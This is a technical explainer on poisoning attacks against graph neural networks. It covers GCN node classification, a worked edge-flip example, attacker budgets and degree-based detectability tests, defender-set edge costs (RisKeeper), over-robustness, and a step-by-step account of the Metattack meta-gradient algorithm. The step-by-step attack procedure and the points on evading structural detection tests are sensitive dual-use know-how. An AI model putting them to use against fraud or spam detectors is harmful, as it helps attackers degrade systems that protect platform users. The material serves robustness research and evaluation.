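# Untargeted Poisoning of Graph Neural Networks Under a Cost Constraint

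## Graph neural networks and attacks on their training graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data consisting of items and the links between them, such as papers and citations or accounts and friendships. It computes a representation of each item from the attributes of that item and its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default model for such data. Their uses include recommendation, fraud detection, drug discovery and traffic forecasting.

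Graph neural networks rely on each item's neighbours, so an attacker can poison the graph by adding or deleting a few links before the model trains. This can lower the model's accuracy even on items whose own attributes and links are unchanged. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph, and a cost constraint limits the number of links they may change.

### Classifying the nodes of a graph

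In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node; for papers, each entry records whether a particular word occurs in the text. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) ignores the direction of citations, which makes A symmetric.

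Each paper also belongs to a class, its topic, but only a few papers are labelled. Semi-supervised node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from A, X and the known labels. On the citation network Cora, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of the nodes. The unlabelled papers are also part of the training, since the model uses their words and links. This setting, called transductive learning, matters for security because the nodes the model must classify are already in the training graph, so anyone who alters their links alters the training data.

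Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard GNN in work on these attacks. One layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW)

where H holds the node representations that enter the layer (X itself, in the first layer), W is a matrix of trainable weights, and σ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters through Â. To build it, add a link from every node to itself, let dᵢ be the number of neighbours of node i plus one, and set

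Âᵢⱼ = 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if i and j share a link or i = j, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying by Â therefore replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, giving less weight to neighbours with many links. This is only loosely an average, because the weights need not add up to one. The usual GCN has two such layers and ends in a softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which is the sum of −ln p over those nodes, where p is the probability the model assigns to a node's correct class.

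Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices merge into one and the model becomes

Z = softmax(Â²XW).

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced this linearised form as a tool for attackers in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. It keeps the two rounds of averaging, so a node's prediction depends on everything within two hops. It also lets an attacker quickly compute the effect of changing an edge.

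Averaging helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. If papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, the words in a paper's neighbours are further evidence of its topic. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, point out that the same mechanism is a major vulnerability, because false evidence spreads along links as easily as true evidence.

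### One added link, worked through

In a small example, four papers have a vocabulary of two words, "theorem" and "neuron". Papers 1 and 4 contain both words, so their feature rows are (1, 1). Paper 2 contains only "theorem", so its row is (1, 0), and paper 3 contains only "neuron", so its row is (0, 1). The only links are between paper 2 and each of the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, W is the identity matrix, so a paper's predicted class is "theory" if its first number is larger after averaging and "neural networks" if its second is.

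With self-links counted, d is 2 for paper 1 and 4 for paper 2. One round of averaging gives paper 1 the row

½ (1, 1) + 1/√8 (1, 0) = (0.854, 0.500),

so the prediction is "theory". Now someone adds a link between papers 1 and 3. Both of them have d = 3 afterwards, and the row for paper 1 becomes

⅓ (1, 1) + 1/√12 (1, 0) + ⅓ (0, 1) = (0.622, 0.667),

which flips the prediction to "neural networks". The new link brings in "neuron" from paper 3. It also dilutes what was there before, since the weight on paper 2 drops from 0.354 to 0.289 simply because paper 1 has one more neighbour.

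A second round of averaging, as in the linearised model, does not rescue the paper:

| Paper 1 | "theorem" | "neuron" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, original graph | 0.854 | 0.500 | theory |
| One round, link added | 0.622 | 0.667 | neural networks |
| Two rounds, original graph | 0.765 | 0.625 | theory |
| Two rounds, link added | 0.672 | 0.713 | neural networks |

Paper 4's own links are unchanged, but its two-round scores move from (0.765, 0.625) to (0.742, 0.579) because it is two hops from both ends of the new edge. Its lead for "theory" grows from 0.140 to 0.163. An edge change that breaks one prediction can strengthen another, so an attacker targeting the whole graph has to consider the combined effect on all predictions.

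The classification margin of a node is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If "theory" is the correct class for paper 1, its margin after two rounds falls from 0.14 to −0.04, and a negative margin means that the model misclassifies the node. Zügner and colleagues compute the margin from probabilities, which keeps it between −1 and 1. *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Lai and colleagues, 2023) computes it from logits, the raw scores before the softmax, which have no such bounds. The two margins have the same sign but differ in size (0.14 in logits is 0.07 in probabilities here), so a threshold or weight tuned to one will not carry over to the other.

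On real graphs too, a single change can be enough to make a GCN misclassify a node. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of attacks, allowed one change per target node on Cora and targeted only nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. With Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues had proposed, the GCN misclassified 33% of the targets after retraining. Some of the targets were easy to attack, since the benchmark picked 10 of every 50 for having the smallest margins and another 10 for having the fewest links.

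### Who changes links, and why

The attacker is usually a fraudster. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) considers an attacker who creates fraudulent accounts in a friendship graph, links them to one another, and may also take over normal users' accounts and link to those. The attacker wants to evade a detector that classifies accounts partly by their connections. Companies have deployed graph-based detectors against malware and fake accounts, but the deployed systems that Wang and Gong cite use collective classification, an older technique that spreads reputation scores along links, rather than GNNs.

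*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), gives two similar examples. A borrower could fake connections to customers with high credit scores, and a spammer could create followers so that a false story gets recommended more often. Sellers can also manipulate reviews and product pages, and someone who hijacks a few accounts can use them to change the prediction for another account that they do not control.

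Nearly all of these people want the model to give a particular wrong answer about particular nodes. The motive for an untargeted attack is less obvious. A competitor or a vandal might want to make a platform's classifier useless, but the literature describes few such scenarios concretely, and none of these papers documents a real incident. Untargeted attacks are probably useful mainly for estimating how far accuracy can fall for a given number of altered links.

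### The vocabulary of attacks

An attack is either poisoning or evasion. In poisoning, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. In evasion, the model has already trained on the clean graph and its weights stay fixed, so the attacker alters only the input at prediction time. The four-paper example kept W fixed, so it showed evasion. Poisoning also affects predictions in a second way, because the model learns the wrong weights from the false links.

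This second channel can account for most of the harm. Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the edges in Cora-ML, another citation network, using Metattack, their method for untargeted poisoning. A model with weights learned on the clean graph still reached 83% accuracy on the altered graph, against 85% on the clean one. With weights learned on the altered graph, accuracy was only 52%, even when the model was tested on the clean graph. The comparison somewhat understates the harm evasion can do, since Metattack chose those edges to spoil training, but it shows that a test with frozen weights can miss most of the harm from poisoning.

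Attacks are targeted or untargeted, depending on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one node, or a small set of nodes, misclassified. The attack is direct if the attacker changes the target's own links or features, and an influencer attack if the attacker may change only other nodes. In an untargeted attack, which some papers call global, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over all the test nodes, regardless of which wrong classes the model predicts.

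Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters as well as the training data and labels. A grey-box attacker sees the graph A, the features X and the training labels, but knows nothing about the model that will be trained on them. A black-box attacker lacks the labels too, but in Jin and colleagues' definition still sees A and X and can query the model for its outputs. Most work on untargeted poisoning assumes a grey-box attacker, who has more access than the name suggests. An ordinary user of a social network cannot see every link, let alone add one between two strangers.

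Still, seeing part of the graph may be enough for some attacks. Wang and Gong found that their targeted attack on collective classification kept working when the attacker saw only 20% of the graph.

### Two nested optimisations

Poisoning is a contest with a fixed order of moves: the attacker picks a graph, and then the victim model, the one whose accuracy is at stake, trains on it. Write G for the original graph, Ĝ for the altered one, and f(Ĝ; θ) for the predictions of a model with weights θ. Zügner and Günnemann state the attacker's problem as

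minimise over Ĝ in Φ(G): attack loss of f(Ĝ; θ̂),

subject to θ̂ = the θ that minimises the training loss of f(Ĝ; θ).

Φ(G) is the set of graphs that the attacker may produce within a budget on edge changes. The second line is the victim's training, which depends on Ĝ, so each candidate graph has its own trained weights. If G replaces Ĝ in the second line only, the problem becomes evasion, because the weights are constant and a single optimisation remains.

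Solving the attacker's problem exactly is infeasible. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and an attack limited to 5% of the number of edges can change 253 of them. The number of ways to choose those 253 pairs has more than 1,100 digits, and testing each choice would require a full training run. Gradient descent does not apply directly either, because an edge is either present or absent and cannot change by a small amount. Attacks differ largely in how they approximate a solution.

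A grey-box attacker also lacks two pieces of information, the first of which is the victim model. He therefore trains a surrogate, computes the edge changes against it, and hopes that they transfer to the victim. The usual surrogate is the linearised model softmax(Â²XW), even when the victim is a full GCN.

The second gap is the labels of the test nodes. The attacker wants the victim to do badly on unlabelled nodes, but he can't compute the error there without knowing the correct classes. He can maximise the loss on the labelled nodes instead, assuming that a model which fits its training data badly will also do badly elsewhere. Or he can train the surrogate on the clean graph and maximise the loss against its predictions for the unlabelled nodes, which are called pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels contain mistakes, probably quite a few, since even on clean graphs a GCN in Zügner and Günnemann's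 experiments misclassified 17% of the unlabelled nodes in Cora-ML and 28% in Citeseer, a third citation network. A grey-box attacker has to use the pseudo-label in place of the correct class when he computes an unlabelled node's margin, so these mistakes affect the margin too. The experimenter uses the true labels of these nodes only afterwards, to score the attack.

### The benchmark graphs

Most of the measurements come from four small graphs. Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks, and PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election.

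| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.5 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 27.4 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 2,879 | 5.7 |

These sizes describe each graph's largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes in which a path joins every pair. The full Cora that Kipf and Welling used has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, and the full Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and 4,732 edges. Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, although Zügner and Günnemann's main results table labels its Cora-ML column "Cora". For the same 2,110 nodes of Citeseer, Zügner and his co-authors count 3,757 edges in both of their papers, while Jin and colleagues and Han and colleagues count 3,668.

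PolBlogs is far denser than the other graphs and has no node features, so a classifier can use only its links. The citation graphs are strongly homophilous, so results on them provide little evidence about networks whose links mostly join different classes.

Experimental set-ups also vary. Han and colleagues label 10% of the nodes. Jin and colleagues also train on 10% but set aside another 10% for validation, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zügner and colleagues label 20% and split it equally between training and validation. Ngo and colleagues concluded from more than 453,000 runs that the choice of target nodes and the way the victim trains can completely distort how strong an attack appears. Their experiments concern targeted attacks, so only the point about training carries over to untargeted ones. Accuracy drops from different papers are therefore comparable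 only if the graph, the split and the victim's training all match.

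## Setting a realistic budget for the attacker

An attacker allowed to rewire the whole graph can ruin any model trained on it, so a drop in accuracy means little unless we know the attacker's budget. Papers usually state the budget as a single percentage, but the same percentage can allow very different amounts of interference, depending on how dense the graph is and which links the attacker can reach.

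### The standard constraint

The usual rule caps the number of edges that the attacker adds or deletes at Δ. Zügner and Günnemann write it as

‖A − A′‖₀ ≤ 2Δ,

where A′ is the altered adjacency matrix and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The 2 is there because every undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. A program that counts entries and omits the 2 allows only half as many edge changes. Δ is normally a share of the edges in the original graph, most often 5%.

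Two more rules limit the graphs that the attacker may produce. He may not isolate a node by deleting its last link, and he may change the distribution of node degrees (the number of links each node has) only slightly. Zügner and colleagues introduced the degree rule because people can't check a large graph by eye as they would an image, so judging whether it looks unaltered requires some measurable property.

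Their test assumes that degrees roughly follow a power law, p(d) ∝ d^(−α), in which most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. The estimate of the exponent is

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)),

where the sum runs over the n nodes whose degree is at least d_min. The test fits one exponent to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both sets of degrees pooled together. It then compares the log-likelihood of the two separate fits with that of the pooled fit. If twice the difference stays below about 0.004, the edge change is allowed. This threshold is very strict. Two sets of degrees drawn independently from the same power law would fail it about 95% of the time, and an altered graph passes only because it is a lightly edited copy of the original.

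### What a 5% rate buys

| Graph | Changes at 5% | Changes per node | Share of all node pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 253 | 0.10 | 0.008% |
| Citeseer | 183 | 0.09 | 0.008% |
| Cora-ML | 399 | 0.14 | 0.010% |
| PolBlogs | 836 | 0.68 | 0.112% |

With the same 5% budget, an attacker on PolBlogs can make nearly seven times as many changes per node as an attacker on Cora. One argument for a percentage budget is that each false link has less effect in a denser graph. The GCN weights links by node degree, so one false link among 27 true ones counts for less than one among four.

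The two effects don't cancel out, at least for Metattack. With the strongest version of that attack at 5%, Zügner and Günnemann found that the GCN's error on the unlabelled nodes rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. That is about 200 more misclassified nodes from 399 changes on Cora-ML, and about 177 more from 836 changes on PolBlogs. Each change causes less than half as many errors on PolBlogs, yet accuracy falls twice as far. Density is probably not the only reason, since PolBlogs also has no node features and only two classes. A 5% budget therefore requires different amounts of effort from the attacker on different graphs, and does different amounts of harm to the model.

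### What the degree test misses

The formula for α depends on the degrees only through their number and the average of their logarithms, so any rewiring that preserves both passes the test. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case in which repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two randomly chosen edges eventually rewires the entire graph without changing any node's degree.

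The rule hardly hinders the attacker either. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on Citeseer with and without it, and the GCN's accuracy fell by nearly the same amount. They conclude that attacks should always obey the rule because it weakens them so little. But that means the rule gives a defender little protection, and results under it are not much more realistic than results under a cap alone.

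Other statistics might reveal the changes. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges that Metattack inserted into Cora-ML with the original ones by the degrees of their endpoints, the distance between the endpoints before the insertion, and edge betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run along an edge. None of the three clearly separated the inserted edges, although the attack had a slight tendency to connect distant, low-degree nodes. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), however, reports averages of ten structural measures, finds markedly higher betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality for altered edges, and recommends such measures for detection. The two findings may be compatible, because averages can differ even when the distributions overlap too much to pick out individual edges.

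Some researchers have added further tests. *Structack* (2021) checks the distribution of local clustering coefficients as well as degrees. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of its pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked, and false links between unrelated nodes tend to lower it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) uses degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. The original test remains in use, and *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) presents it as what keeps Nettack's structural changes unnoticeable. Passing any of these tests shows only that the chosen statistic changed little. A platform also has information that no graph statistic contains, such as when each link appeared and which account created it.

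### Limits per node and limits on access

A cap on the total number of changes does not restrict where they go, so an attacker could concentrate all 253 on a few dozen nodes. Targeted attacks have always needed a local limit. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) allowed a single deletion within two hops of the target, on the grounds that two or more would no longer be a small modification in a graph with few links per node. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a looser convention that sets the budget to the target's degree.

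An untargeted attack can have a local limit as well as a global one, and which limit stops the attacker first depends on the graph. Suppose that no node may take part in more than one change. On Cora, the attacker can still make all 253 changes that the global limit allows, which touch 506 nodes, a fifth of the graph. On PolBlogs, the attacker runs out of nodes after 611 of the 836 changes allowed.

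Few attackers can alter every link, so a realistic budget should limit access as well as the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues let the experimenter choose a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to have at least one end in that set. An attacker who controls 25 nodes of Cora, about 1%, can reach 61,800 of the 3.1 million node pairs. If he must control both ends, for instance because the other side has to accept a link, he can reach only 300. A budget of 253 changes, a 5% rate, would then mean altering 84% of the pairs he can reach, which is not a small intervention from his point of view.

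Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, tested a limit on which nodes an attacker can access. They argue that someone attacking a social network usually has a few bot accounts and cannot alter celebrities' accounts. Their attacker may alter at most 1% of the nodes, and none whose degree exceeds a cap. They set the cap at the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% or 30% of nodes. The attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions. The attacker uses only the graph's links to find nodes that a short random walk from elsewhere in the graph is likely to reach, and avoids neighbours of nodes already chosen.

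With the 10% cap on Cora, this attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5%, while attacking randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 81.3%. The same budget did far more harm to JK-Net, a deeper GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, lowering one seven-layer version from 86.2% to 52.7%. Under the tighter 30% cap, accuracy was 80.7% for the GCN and 59.1% for JK-Net. These experiments changed node features at test time, adding the same vector to every chosen node, so the figures do not apply to poisoning by edge changes. The same form of limit can be used for poisoning, but its effect should again be expected to depend heavily on the victim model.

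An attacker with limited access can also add new nodes instead of changing existing edges. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) takes this approach, calling changes to existing edges impractical in the real world. The budget then limits the number of new nodes and the number of edges per new node, and it can't be converted exactly into a number of edge changes.

### Two meanings of "cost-aware"

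So far, every edge change has cost the same. Two lines of work use the term "cost-aware" but treat this assumption in opposite ways. Han and colleagues keep it. Their CA-attack has the same budget Δ as any other attack and tries to use it well by weighting each node's loss according to its classification margin. "Cost" in their work refers to the limited number of changes.

In the other line of work, some changes cost more than others. This matters once an attacker can alter features as well as links. Zügner and colleagues count either change as one unit, so changing a word in a paper costs as much as changing a citation. When Zügner and Günnemann let Metattack choose between the two on Citeseer, with changes amounting to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when it could change only edges. They attribute the lower error to the equal costs, because they expect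 an edge change to have a stronger effect, and they suggest using different costs in future work. The difference is within the uncertainty of the two figures, so it is weak evidence for any explanation, but the case for different costs doesn't depend on it.

### Prices that the defender sets

Liao, Fu and colleagues, in *Value at Adversarial Risk*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2024, give the pricing to the defender. Their method, RisKeeper, assigns a cost cᵢ to every node, and changing the edge between i and j costs the attacker cᵢ + cⱼ. In a communication network, for example, a defender might raise the cost of a device with a stricter firewall or multi-factor authentication. The problem is

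minimise over c, maximise over A′: L(A′) − λ Σ(cᵢ + cⱼ),

subject to Σ(cᵢ + cⱼ) ≤ ε,

where both sums run over the changed edges, L is the classification loss, ε is the attacker's budget and λ expresses how much he minds spending it. The defender has a budget too, otherwise he would make everything prohibitively expensive. In the experiments the costs could add up to at most 0.995 per node.

RisKeeper solves this by alternating between the two sides. For the attacker, it gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 and moves these numbers in the direction that increases the objective. If the total cost then exceeds the budget ε, it subtracts μ times each pair's cost from that pair's number and clips the result to between 0 and 1, choosing μ so that the total cost equals ε. Suppose two candidate edges have the numbers 0.9 and 0.8 and cost 3 and 1, and the budget is 2. Before the correction,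 the total cost is 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.5. With μ = 0.15, the numbers become 0.45 and 0.65, which brings the total cost to exactly 2 and ranks the higher-cost edge below the other one. At the end, the method treats the numbers as probabilities and samples edge changes until it finds a set within the budget.

The defender uses a GCN with an extra output layer to compute a cost for every node. Gradient descent adjusts this network to raise the cost of the edges that the attack has just chosen, and the attack then runs again with the new costs. The loop resembles adversarial training, except that it updates the costs instead of the classifier.

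Liao and colleagues then trained ordinary GCNs on graphs poisoned by the same attack. The table gives their test accuracy in per cent under equal costs and under learned costs.

| Graph | No attack | ε = 0.08 × edges, equal | ε = 0.08 × edges, learned | ε = 0.24 × edges, equal | ε = 0.24 × edges, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.1 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 64.9 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 60.5 |
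| Amazon Computers | 88.2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.7 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 |

With the small budget, the learned prices prevent most of the damage on the citation graphs but less on the two Amazon graphs, in which links join products that people often buy together. With the large budget, the benefit shrinks, and on both Amazon graphs the learned prices do worse than equal ones. Liao and colleagues say the benefit shrinks because an attacker with a larger budget can ignore the costs. The reversal probably also occurs because raising some prices under a fixed total means lowering others, which leaves many low-priced edges for an attacker with a large budget to buy.

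The budgets in this table allow fewer edge changes than they seem to. When every node has a cost of 0.995, changing an edge costs 1.99, so a budget of 0.08 times the number of edges allows changes to about 4% of them. The vector form of the problem lists every pair twice, so if the code counts the cost of both entries, the figure is about 2%. Although the formula also penalizes total cost, in effect only the hard limit ε restrains the attacker. Liao and colleagues set λ to 0.001 divided by the number of edges, so at the smaller budget the penalty is at most 0.00008, which is negligible next to a typical cross-entropy loss.

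A separate comparison puts accuracy on Cora with equal costs at 69.8% ± 8.4, while the table has 73.9%, so the gain from learned costs there is somewhere between five and nine points. The largest gain is over "no cost protections", under which accuracy on Cora drops to 34.4%. If that means costs of zero, the budget does not limit the attacker at all, and equal costs would be the only fair baseline. When Liao and colleagues switched to a version of Metattack subject to the same costs, with budgets of 0.01 to 0.03 times the number of edges, learned costs beat equal ones by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, well within the error bars. So there is good evidence that learned costs work at small budgets against the attack they were learned from, but little evidence that they work against other attacks.

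The learned costs also give some idea of where a graph is weak. Liao and colleagues averaged them over small patterns of nodes and recommend guarding stars of one node with three neighbours, rings of four nodes, and triangles with one extra node attached. They consider triangles and fully linked groups of four nodes robust. But on Amazon Computers, the fully linked group of four had the highest average cost of any pattern, so the list is not a reliable general rule for defenders.

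### How much a single change is worth

If edge changes can differ in price, they certainly differ in effect. Fang and colleagues propose a score for an added edge, which they call link noise. For a target u and a possible new neighbour v it is

LN(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √((|Nᵤ| + 1)(|Nᵥ| + 1)),

where |Nᵤ| is the number of neighbours of u, counting u itself. The denominator gives the weight that a GCN would assign to the new link. DIS measures how much the two nodes differ, as the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for them. A false link therefore does the most harm if it comes from a node that seems to belong to another class and has few links of its own.

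The weight alone varies widely with the choice of new neighbour. For a target with four links, a new neighbour that had one link before gets a weight of 0.24, and one that had 100 links gets 0.04. A budget that only counts links treats both additions the same.

Link noise is useful for shortlisting links but is an imperfect measure of their strength. Fang and colleagues tested the score with targeted attacks on trained models, adding as many links as the target already had. On Cora, adding the links with the highest scores fooled a GCN on 75% of the targets, compared with 90% for Nettack. Using the score only to shortlist links, then checking each one's effect on the surrogate, raised the figure to 94% and took about a quarter of Nettack's time.

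A budget expressed as total link noise would be closer to an attack's real strength than a count of links, but it would overstate attacks that add several links to one node, because the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For one node in Cora, the best single link lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.32, the best pair by 0.45 and the best three by 0.47. The link noise score also covers only added links, and Fang and colleagues restrict it to homophilous graphs.

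### When the right answer changes too

A budget can also be large enough to change a node's correct class. If an attacker replaces most of a node's links, the original class may no longer be the best answer, in which case a model that changes its prediction has made no mistake. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* argued that its altered graphs were very likely still valid because each change was tiny and the features stayed the same. Nobody can check this on real graphs, because the correct rule for assigning classes is unknown.

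Gosch and colleagues got around the problem by generating graphs from a known rule. In their contextual stochastic block model, each node first gets one of two classes with equal probability. Its features come from a normal distribution centred on that class's mean. It then links to each node of its own class with probability p and to each node of the other class with probability q. The reference is the best possible classifier, which can be computed because the rule is known. It always picks the more probable class given the graph, the features and the known labels.

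A change is an adversarial example if it flips the GNN's correct prediction but leaves the reference's prediction the same. If it flips the reference's prediction but not the GNN's, Gosch and colleagues call the GNN over-robust, since the evidence no longer supports its prediction. A conventional test would miss this problem. It would find a model that assigns every node to the same class perfectly robust, because no attack can change its predictions.

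The model also makes it possible to calculate when the answer should change. If the two classes are the same size, and a node has a links to class 1 and b links to class 2, the links contribute

(a − b) · ln[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

to the log-odds of class 1. Each edge change moves a − b by one. A node with three links, all to its own class, has a − b = 3, so three changes bring the contribution to zero and leave only the features. In one of the settings that Gosch and colleagues use, the means of the two classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the features alone then point to the wrong class for 23% of nodes. A budget equal to the target's degree, which is common in targeted attacks, takes such a node exactly to this point. With one more change, the links favour the other class.

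In the experiments on these synthetic graphs, the attacker could add or remove a limited number of a single node's links after training. For most nodes, a large fraction of the graphs within the usual budgets were past the point at which the reference switches. Every GNN that Gosch and colleagues assessed was over-robust, and a considerable part of the robustness measured by conventional tests was over-robustness. They saw similar patterns on real graphs. Combining the GNNs with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, significantly reduced over-robustness without lowering test accuracy or resistance to true adversarial examples.

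Saying that "the true label changes" is imprecise, because an attacker's links change what an ideal observer should conclude about a node's class, not the class itself. In the block model, the class is set first and the links are generated from it. Likewise, a false citation in Cora doesn't change what a paper is about. Errors past the point where the ideal observer's conclusion changes still harm people who rely on the classifier, but they don't reveal a flaw in the model, because no model could be expected to avoid them with the same data.

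It is uncertain how much this affects untargeted poisoning, because Gosch and colleagues studied attacks on one node at a time after training. With a 5% budget, the average node in Cora gains or loses only 0.2 links, far too few to matter. But some nodes have only one or two links, and a single false link can already balance their true ones. An attack that concentrates on these nodes could push a fair number of them past that balance within a small total budget.

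### Choosing and stating a budget

For someone who has to run or judge a test, these points suggest the following procedure.

1. Decide who the attacker is and which pairs of nodes he can alter. State whether he must control one end of a link or both, and how many pairs that leaves him.
2. Set Δ as a number of undirected edges. Report it as a rate and per node as well, together with the node and edge counts of the exact version of the graph.
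3. Add a limit per node. Allowing fewer changes than the node has links is a reasonable default, because it keeps the original neighbours in the majority wherever they all share the node's class. It also puts nodes with a single link out of reach.
4. If some changes are harder to make than others, give each a price and say how many changes the budget buys at the average price. Always include a run with equal prices.
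5. Apply the degree test if the results have to be comparable with earlier work, but don't cite it as proof that nobody would notice. If the real system has a detector, run that.
6. Report accuracy at several budgets, including zero and the standard 5%. Use the true labels to count the nodes whose neighbours from other classes equal or outnumber those from their own class after the attack but did not before, and give the accuracy with and without these nodes.

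For Cora, the resulting statement could read: "We use the largest connected component, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 undirected edges. The attacker may add or delete up to 253 edges (5% of the total, or 0.10 per node) between any two nodes. Every change counts equally toward this limit, and the number of changes at each node must be smaller than its degree. We apply the degree test with a threshold of 0.004."

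## Choosing edge changes with meta-gradients

Within the budget, the attacker has to choose among millions of candidate edge changes. Zügner and Günnemann presented Metattack in 2019 as the first poisoning attack on a GNN's overall accuracy. It estimates the effect of every candidate change from a single training run.

Metattack chooses edge changes with a meta-gradient, a derivative taken through the whole of training. The technique comes from work on tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that stay constant while a model trains. In that work, the meta-gradient shows how to adjust a hyperparameter to improve the trained model. Metattack instead treats the graph as a hyperparameter and looks for changes that make the trained model worse.

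### The algorithm

The strongest version at the usual 5% budget, Meta-Self, works as follows.

1. Train the surrogate softmax(Â²XW) on the original graph with the known labels, and use it to predict a pseudo-label for every unlabelled node. These pseudo-labels stay the same from here on.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it on the current graph for T steps.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of the trained surrogate on the unlabelled nodes, using the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.
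4. Differentiate this loss with respect to every entry of A, going back through all T training steps.
5. Flip the sign of the derivative for every pair of nodes that already share an edge, because the only possible change there is a deletion.
6. Take the highest-scoring pair that the constraints allow, and add or delete its edge.
7. Go back to step 2 with the new graph, until the budget runs out.

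Zügner and Günnemann trained the surrogate for 100 steps to choose each edge change. A 5% attack on Cora-ML makes 399 changes, so it takes about 40,000 training steps in total.

To compute the derivative in step 4, the attack treats each entry of A as continuous, although it can only be 0 or 1. The attack then uses the slope at 0 to predict the effect of changing the entry to 1. Each prediction is an extrapolation and can be wrong, but retraining after every change keeps the errors from accumulating.

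### Differentiating through training

Suppose that the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇_θ L_train(A, θₜ).

Every step uses A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A too. The derivative of the loss L that the attacker wants to raise therefore has two parts:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA).

The first part is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay constant, which is all that an evasion attack needs. The second is the effect of the edge on the weights. To compute it, differentiate the training step itself:

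dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α · d/dA [∇_θ L_train(A, θₜ)],

starting from dθ₀/dA = 0, since the random initial weights do not depend on the graph. The term in brackets depends on A both directly and through θₜ, so this step involves second derivatives of the training loss.

A toy case with one weight θ and one edge of adjustable strength a shows how the effect builds up. The training loss is ½(θ − a)², so training pulls θ towards a. With d = dθ/da, the recursion becomes dₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)dₜ + α. If α = 0.1, d starts at 0, rises to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27 over the first three steps, and reaches 0.65 after ten steps and almost 1 after 100. If the attacker's loss depends only on θ, the first part of the derivative is always zero, so an attacker who ignored training would conclude that the edge has no effect.

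In practice, programs don't store dθ/dA, which for Cora-ML would have about 80 billion entries, one for each combination of a weight and a node pair. Backpropagation avoids the need to by working backwards from the loss through the training steps, which requires storing the 100 sets of weights, or about two million numbers.

The score of a pair (u, v) is then

S(u, v) = (dL/daᵤᵥ) · (1 − 2aᵤᵥ),

where aᵤᵥ is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 if not. If the derivative is 0.03 for an unlinked pair and −0.05 for a linked pair, the scores are 0.03 and 0.05, and the attacker deletes the existing edge first.

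The sign is easy to get wrong in code. Zügner and Günnemann define the attack loss as the negative cross-entropy, to be minimised, but their equations then select the pair with the highest score. Their pseudocode differentiates the ordinary cross-entropy, as above, which gives the correct sign. A program that followed the equations literally would pick the changes that help the victim most.

### Variants and results

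Meta-Train differs from Meta-Self only in its attack loss, which it computes on the labelled nodes with their true labels. Both need second derivatives and the full record of the weights, so Zügner and Günnemann also tried versions that need less computation and memory.

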